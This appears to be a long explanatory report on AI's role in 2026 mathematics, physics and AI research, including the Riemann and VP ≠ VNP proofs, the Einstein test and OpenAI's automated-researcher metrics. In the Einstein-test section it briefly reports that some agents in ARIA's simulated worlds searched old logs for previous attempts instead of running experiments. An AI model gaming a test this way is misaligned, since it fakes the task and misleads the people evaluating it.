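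On the same day OpenAI published a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Phones, medical scanners and audio software do this constantly. The standard method, from 1965, takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and many experts thought that was the best possible. OpenAI's first algorithm was only very slightly faster. On November 24 OpenAI followed it with a method that takes about n√(log n) steps in the standard theoretical model of such calculations, and a Lean-checked proof that no method in that model can do better. For a million measurements, log n is about 20, so the count falls from about 20 million to 4.5 million. These counts leave out constant factors, which could easily be large enough to make the new method slower on real computers.

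### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

It concerns prime numbers, those above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer further along. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion, the true number is 37,607,912,018, and the formula is too high by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is always about this good. If π(x) is the true number of primes up to x, then for every x above 2,657:

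|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

For a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the number of primes.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine the error. The zeros are complex numbers, and each one adds a wave to the number of primes. The wave from a zero with real part r grows roughly like x to the power r. The important zeros are symmetric around the line where r = 1/2, so if one lay to the left of the line, another would lie to the right and add a larger wave. Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the line, which would keep the error as small as it can be.

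Claude had already made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that bound to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The model's attempt at the full hypothesis failed.

An expert and a model worked together for months on the successful proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They also proved a generalised version, which covers a family of similar functions.

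Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so people checked the proof by computer instead of reading it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University each compiled the code. Others ran it through independently written versions of Lean's kernel to rule out a bug. Two other programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's main library. The Lean community announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

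### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own about four hours after that, as 张 reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The two proofs share some ideas but differ at important points. Anthropic says an internal version of Claude found the argument, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean.

The theorem is about two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply them, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works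 through the table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. Because of the minus signs, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. A computer can use this to turn most of the table into zeros, so it needs only a few thousand operations. The permanent doesn't have this property. The fastest known method for computing it with addition and multiplication takes roughly twice as much work for each extra row, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026).

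In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method could make the permanent easy to compute. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas for which the number of additions and multiplications needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. VNP also includes formulas like the permanent, which add up a huge number of cases. The proofs show that the permanent is not in VP, so the two classes are different.

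This is an algebraic version of P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. P versus NP remains open. An ordinary computer can manipulate the individual 0s and 1s that make up a number, so it might have shortcuts that addition and multiplication don't allow. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that ruling out those shortcuts would still take new methods, while Tom Gur of Cambridge said the result went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

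### Why mathematics moved first

Automatic proof checking helps AI in two ways. First, in training, a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward the correct proofs without paying anyone to grade them, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. This kind of problem is close to ideal by Hassabis's three criteria for problems that suit AI, because the number of possible proofs is vast, the kernel can determine whether each one is correct, and the system can generate as much new data as it needs.

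The second is that a model needs only one of its attempts to succeed. Suppose it has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on any one attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Lean lets a computer pick out the correct proofs, so a person doesn't have to read 500 that look convincing.

Checking proofs has become quicker even without Lean. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems to Vakil.

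Easy checking only partly explains the progress in mathematics. General-purpose models won olympiad gold with proofs in ordinary English, and more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code. Mathematics also has other advantages, including centuries of published arguments for models to learn from. But easy checking is still an advantage that drug design lacks. If each of a model's drug ideas has a 1% chance of being right, nobody can run 500 clinical trials to find out which ones work.

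### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a protest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that AI companies damage mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

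The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine produces the answer directly, the answer is still true, but that process may never happen. The medallists also object to rushed announcements that give earlier researchers too little credit. They worry about students too, because supervisors choose problems partly to develop a student's skills.

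By September 18 more than 7,000 people had signed. Less than three weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which made relations worse. A group called the Human Mathematics Association described the release as a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the group's statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and that correcting papers was a normal part of research.

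Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign. Mathematicians, Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He belongs nearer the first group and doesn't want to tell people like himself that their attitude is wrong. But he supports the medallists on one point. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and learned a great deal about sequences from the attempt. (He has had early and free access to OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company.)

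In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen writes that the objections "will not age well". He is a mathematician who works for Google DeepMind, so he has an interest in the matter. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, including a classification of certain algebraic structures whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In the same post, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but blames universities as well as companies. He says universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, so it is odd to complain when a machine turns out to be good at producing papers. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026) that he expects enormous benefits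 from AI in his own field, including some that nobody can yet foresee.

The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is the best example of what the medallists feared. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why in a form a person could follow. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects extracting the ideas to take years. Even a readable paper may not help if it doesn't match the code. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean proof are different arguments, so the computer check covers only the Lean proof.

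But a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Many published results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and all of those became firm theorems at once. Some AI proofs are also readable. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people could digest them, and the first, on frictionless fluids, had a proof that people could read. The medallists are right that a solved problem no longer guarantees a new insight, but whether that matters depends on what someone wants the theorem for.

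### Was the forecast too low?

OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries in 2026 was clearly too low for mathematics. AI had made very small discoveries before the year began, and the unit distance result went beyond those in May. By November AI had helped to solve two Millennium problems, which are more significant than anything OpenAI needed to promise for 2028.

Readers would naturally have concluded that OpenAI didn't expect significant discoveries in 2026, because it put them in a separate sentence with a date two years later. That holds even though the forecast of small discoveries was a minimum, in the sense that a system that can make large discoveries can make small ones too. The mathematical results also fit OpenAI's own description of AI discovery, which included making people more effective, even though people supplied the method for Navier–Stokes and guided the work on Riemann.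 The forecast, which proved too low, came within a month of OpenAI exaggerating what its model had done.

OpenAI didn't give separate dates for different fields. It named materials science, drug development and climate modelling as areas that AI would speed up, but didn't say when. In biology, "very small discoveries" fairly describes what its general-purpose models achieved in 2026, such as the 35 designed proteins that bound to their targets. The forecast was too low for mathematics but may have been about right for laboratory science, and being early in one doesn't show that OpenAI will be early in the other. Medical results also take longer to confirm. Insilico's Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will take years, whereas the Lean community confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one day.

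## The Einstein test and the hope for new physics

Most of AI's mathematical results in 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. Hassabis's proposed test of AGI would also require new ideas, because a model would have to find Einstein's theory of relativity with only the knowledge of the early 1900s.

### Two versions of the test

At a conference in September 2025, Hassabis suggested a knowledge cutoff of 1901, to see whether a model could find special relativity as Einstein did in 1905. The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* has the transcript. Special relativity describes how measurements of space and time depend on motion. In February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, he moved the cutoff to 1911 and the target to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a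 true test of whether we have a full AGI system". (The transcript dates general relativity to 1950, a slip for 1915.)

Reports of his *Wall Street Journal* profile that October differ on which version of the test he gave. Kanchwala reports a knowledge cutoff of 1911 with general relativity as the target, while the Ukrainian site InternetUA reports a cutoff of 1901 with all of Einstein's famous 1905 papers as the target, which also covered particles of light and the evidence for atoms.

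The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff year. In 1907 Einstein realised that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he published a paper using this idea to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would therefore start with the founding insight of general relativity, but it would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and find the equations. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have none of Einstein's ideas, but it would only have to derive special relativity, which was a smaller step and which other physicists had come close to by 1905.

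### What the test would measure

Unlike a student taking an exam, Einstein had to find the question himself and develop the concepts needed to answer it. Physicists in the 1880s believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth was moving through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz reconciled this result with the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink in their direction of travel.

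The required factor is √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The Earth moves at 30 kilometres a second, so its diameter would shrink by about 6 centimetres, just enough to hide the effect. Einstein derived the same factor from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion and that they all measure the same speed of light. He didn't need an ether, but he had to give up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

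Lorentz's finished theory predicted the same measurements as Einstein's, so fit to the data alone couldn't distinguish them. The Einstein test measures whether a model can identify that the premises need changing, which a test of prediction can't show.

The Einstein test is also very hard to pass. Thousands of physicists could read the same journals in 1911, but only Einstein got to general relativity, so a system could fail the test and still be a better physicist than almost anyone alive.

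### Attempts with old text

By the standards of modern AI, very little text survives from before 1911. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) from before 1900. Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3 models in 2024, nearly 700 times as many. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On that basis, 22 billion tokens are enough for a tiny model with about one billion parameters.

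Models this small reason poorly about any subject. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that GPT-1900, a model of the same size and period as Hla's, scored 36.7% on an easy set of school science questions and 23.9% on a harder set, where guessing would score about 25%. Some of the questions are about modern science, so the comparison is a little unfair. Developers could generate more training text with a modern model, but that model has been trained on relativity and could reveal it in the text. It might be safer to strengthen a historical model by training it on mathematics with automatic checking, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

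Hla gave Machina Mirabilis descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists around 1900 and asked it to explain them. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, says the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light particles. But the model couldn't develop the suggestion, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

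Even a better answer would have been hard to interpret, because Hla's prompts contained hints. To test for general relativity, he gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led Einstein to connect gravity with acceleration. Asking the model about one puzzling experiment also reveals that the experiment matters. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and had to decide for themselves which ones pointed to a new theory.

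Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. 张 reports that Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. To check for leaks, the 1913 model's developers wrote questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A model can pass such a check and still have been trained on text about relativity, and one stray encyclopaedia article might spoil the test.

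Judges would also have to decide what counts as success. One objective check is the orbit of Mercury, which turns slightly more than Newton's law allows. In general relativity, the extra angle for each orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, and a and e are the average size and the elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which is what astronomers had measured. But the right number doesn't prove that a model has the right theory. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall matched Mercury's orbit by having gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Judges would have to look at the concepts, and they could easily disagree about a theory that was half right.

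*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version that covers other breakthroughs too. The system could ask for an experiment, and people would reply depending on whether anyone could have done it at the time. Using several discoveries would make a lucky guess less likely, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of text.

Other researchers avoid historical text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns known discoveries into puzzles without the technical vocabulary, although a strong model might still recognise them. The British government research agency ARIA (2026) puts agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules, so they cannot recall the answers from training. In early runs, some agents searched old logs for previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

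In a simpler experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave a model data from many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would find one law of gravity, but it produced a different wrong law for each system.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Today's leading models are far stronger than any of these historical ones and extremely good at the calculations theoretical physicists do every day. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. Each has a definite answer that is easy to check but hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

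Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its conditions. One problem is to calculate when information would begin to escape from an object similar to a black hole, using four dimensions instead of the paper's five. An agent has to find the paper, adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and read off the answer. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru who co-wrote the original paper and helped lead the project, took about a day to do this.

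The team tested five agents, first with web search and then without it.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. The team ran each test only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from 89% to almost 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's smaller models, so its score doesn't measure DeepMind's best work.

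Scores rose quickly during the project. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results in September, and that Astra then solved nearly 90%. According to 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), the team gave Astra the human solutions so that it could find its mistakes, and it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and agreed, which raised Astra's score to 49. It failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that had produced it.

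Agents did almost as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from obscure papers. Chandra and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Such memorisation is very useful in an assistant, but it makes it harder to tell how much of an answer is original.

The team graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems, also checks the derivations and finds that models still leave out necessary arguments and misunderstand the structure of a theory. But older tests may make models look worse than they are. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) had experts regrade several of these tests and found that the grading was often at fault.

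Raju doesn't plan a second edition of his test, because anything much harder would be an open research question.

### New results in physics

Physicists have begun to use AI on open questions too. In February 2026, a group working with OpenAI showed that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can happen, though physicists had generally assumed it couldn't. The physicists identified the problem, and OpenAI's model found a simple general formula to replace their complicated expressions. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) describes the physicists' finding as the main result, but adds that the formula makes further work possible.

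Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, had been stuck for about a decade on a problem about jamming, the process by which loose grains lock together into a solid. Dumé (2026) reports in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* how AI helped him. Parisi and Francesco Zamponi then published a proof of a relationship between the numbers that describe how grains behave near the jamming point.

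In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had completed a "nine-loop" calculation in particle physics. Physicists calculate what happens when particles collide by adding up a series of corrections, and each extra loop is a finer correction that is usually much harder to work out. The physicist behind the blog 4 gravitons had joked in August that AI only counts when it gets to your own field, and followed up a month later with *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026).

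These are real contributions, but in each case people had already identified the problem. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. At the end of November, 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) found no major discovery that physicists credited to AI. It mentions a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory (the mathematics behind the nuclear forces) that passed review but confirmed what physicists already believed. It puts physics six to twelve months behind mathematics.

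### Solving a problem and posing one

Posing a good problem is a large part of solving it, and general relativity is a clear example. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that Einstein's equations are the only ones that connect the curvature of four-dimensional spacetime with the matter in it, conserve energy and momentum, and contain no derivatives higher than second order. Only two constants have to come from observation. The difficult part was realising that gravity might be curvature. After Einstein explained the problem in lectures in the summer of 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert was soon close to finding the same equations.

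Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about everyday research. Physicists have to build a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation before an agent has anything to solve. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, agents are poor at this, and when asked for new problems they concentrate on details that physicists find dull. These are impressions that the team hasn't measured.

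Hassabis calls this ability scientific taste and thinks it is probably the hardest thing for machines to copy. At the Bengaluru event, IISc's director, Govindan Rangarajan, suggested that a common training method makes the problem worse. Developers often reward a model for answers that many people like, which pulls it towards average opinions. He would rather have one great scientist train a model as they would an apprentice.

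### Can search produce original ideas?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack the mechanism for a discovery like Einstein's. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He says models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he also thinks they can choose between known explanations, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet described in words. Einstein had too little data for induction, and deduction couldn't give him his starting assumptions.

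Zahavy concedes that a model given those assumptions could probably derive general relativity. He thinks it might find the assumptions itself if it could also simulate the physical world, much as Einstein imagined himself in a falling lift.

The opposing view is that a long enough search will find original ideas if there is a good way to check the results. Zahavy attributes one version to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who regards discovery as a search for the shortest program that explains the observations. Such a search could have settled on Hall's altered law of gravity if it had considered only Mercury's orbit, which Hall's law explained with a much smaller change than Einstein's. But calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out Hall's law by 1903, so a search that checked its theories against more of the evidence would have rejected it.

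Einstein's own work also involved a lot of searching. He wrote down nearly the right equations in 1912, wrongly rejected them, published an incorrect theory in 1913 and returned to the right approach in 1915. The writer Ian Leslie, commenting on Zahavy's argument, compares great scientists' deep convictions, such as Einstein's belief in a unified universe, to rules that guide a search. If the comparison is right, developers could in principle give a machine similar rules.

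Mullainathan takes a position between the two. 张 reports that he considers OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced small new abstractions and didn't simply try every possibility. But it built them from ideas already in the literature. He thinks developers should judge AI's theories by their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict.

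The evidence so far doesn't settle the argument. The historical models failed, but they also fail at school science, so their failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. Models that succeed at physics have already read about relativity, so they can't show whether they would have discovered it. The most convincing evidence for the search view would be an AI that, without being asked, posed a question that physicists then chose to work on.

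### New theories still need experiments

Hassabis hopes to use AGI to find "the next level" of physics, by which he means questions about the nature of reality. One obvious target is a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. Some researchers have already used Astra to develop proposals, according to 虎嗅网, but neither an experiment nor a proof checker can show whether the proposals are right.

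A computer can check a theory's mathematics, but many consistent theories don't describe the real universe. The Greek site Newpost reports that Marcela Carena, who runs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, says physicists have to look to nature to choose between them. For quantum gravity, the most direct test would need particle energies almost a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful accelerator.

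A theory proposed by an AI would be much easier to confirm if it explained a measurement that physicists already have. General relativity passed its first test in November 1915, before Einstein had finished the equations, because astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years. Testing its prediction of gravitational waves required new detectors, and physicists didn't observe the waves until 2015.

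## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by 2028

OpenAI wants to automate AI research first. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for a new detector or a clinical trial. For example, they can test a change to a training method by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing them within hours or days.

On October 28, 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two targets on a livestream. They hoped to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal.

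### Why AI research comes first

OpenAI puts building an automated AI researcher ahead of any single discovery because a better general-purpose model could help in every field. A new superconductor would mainly help engineers, but an AI that found a better way to train models would give biologists, mathematicians and materials scientists a stronger assistant. OpenAI's September 6 announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives two more reasons. Automated research could make advanced AI cheap enough for people everywhere to use, and it could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

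The gains could also compound through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of models speeds up research on the next. Whether they do depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find, which nobody knows. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months and doubles the speed of research. If the next one requires 1.5 times as much work, it will take nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and the one after that will take less than seven if the pattern continues. If the next one requires three times as much work, it will take 18 months, so progress will slow down even though research is faster.

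Other fields would benefit by different amounts, since a better model doesn't make patients respond to a drug any sooner.

### How OpenAI defined the two targets

Altman was fairly cautious in 2025, calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become overloaded and that he preferred to aim for "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

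In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as an autonomous system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's September definition describes a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had therefore settled on "a few days" six months before the deadline and didn't invent it to fit the result. But the later wording dropped "autonomous" and required the tasks to be well defined. It reasonably describes what human interns do, though it is easier to satisfy than the March version.

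The 2028 target is still vague. Pachocki told Heaven he pictured "a whole research lab in a data center". In September, OpenAI described a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes the target to mean a system that sets its own research questions, but OpenAI's wording doesn't require that.

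### The evidence from September

OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, the agents' total workdays had been lower than the humans'.

The figure measures how long agents run, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours generates 3.1 agent-workdays, even if all four fail. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, makes the same point and concludes that the figure doesn't mean research is going three times as fast.

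Spending is another measure of use. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so its own costs may be much lower. It also counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. By October, the median had risen to $2,400 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a report on OpenAI's November update. Switching to more expensive models may explain some of the rise.

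Other measures are closer to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power by August. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. These changes suggest that agents are good at fixing the everyday problems that hold up experiments.

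OpenAI also classified the agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six activities: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents did more of all six in August than in January. The largest increase was in code for research and infrastructure, which grew by about 198,000 output tokens per researcher per day, according to 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. High-level planning remained a minimal share of agents' output. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

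To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

The November update, which used a revised method, gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human help:

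| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement, but researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate could rise without the agents getting better if researchers learned to avoid unsuitable tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed. Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

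### Whether OpenAI could have missed the target

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. Companies often do this, and it doesn't by itself make the result wrong. The larger problem is that the definition has no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. OpenAI said only that the system "can" carry out tasks of a few days, so a system that finished one such task in ten could arguably qualify.

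The text of the September announcement also gives no success rate for tasks lasting several days, even though the definition includes them. The October figures allow a rough guess. The unaided success rate fell from 46% on tasks of about three hours to 35% on tasks of about six, a drop of about a quarter. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling of task length, agents would finish about 20% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) without help. They would finish more with human direction, which the definition allows.

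OpenAI's claim is therefore believable if "intern" means someone who does useful work with frequent correction, but it isn't established if an intern has to finish most multi-day tasks. The target was so vague that OpenAI could hardly have missed it, since almost any capable coding agent could have met the looser definition by September 2026.

OpenAI could avoid this problem in 2028 by publishing a set of research projects in advance, saying how many the system has to complete and with how much help, and letting outsiders judge the results. The projects would have to include choosing a promising question, because agents hardly do that part of research at present.

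### Is AI research actually getting faster?

Even a very good automated intern might not speed up AI research much. Researchers have tried to measure AI's effect in several ways, and they tend to find larger effects on activity than on results.

Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, calculated that this implied researchers' effective output had at least doubled (Kwa, 2026). Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

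In a November survey of OpenAI's staff, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents. By that estimate, six people with agents can do about as much work as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. METR (2026) noted in July that only four of 18 respondents to a survey about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Such answers are weak evidence. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited earlier research showing that people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

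#### OpenAI's training data

OpenAI published a measure of results in November. Developers first train a general-purpose model to predict the next token in a text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a better model has a lower loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

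OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the results. Loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The timing makes it hard to credit the agents. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly, and agents' running time didn't overtake human labour until June. Models released in February or March came from research done well before that.

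*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Brockman had described a model from around March as two years of research coming together. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas if agents are responsible, it should keep falling quickly or fall even faster.

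Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, two broad capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing out a long answer. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved in 2026, but poor evidence that AI caused the improvement.

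#### Anthropic's figures

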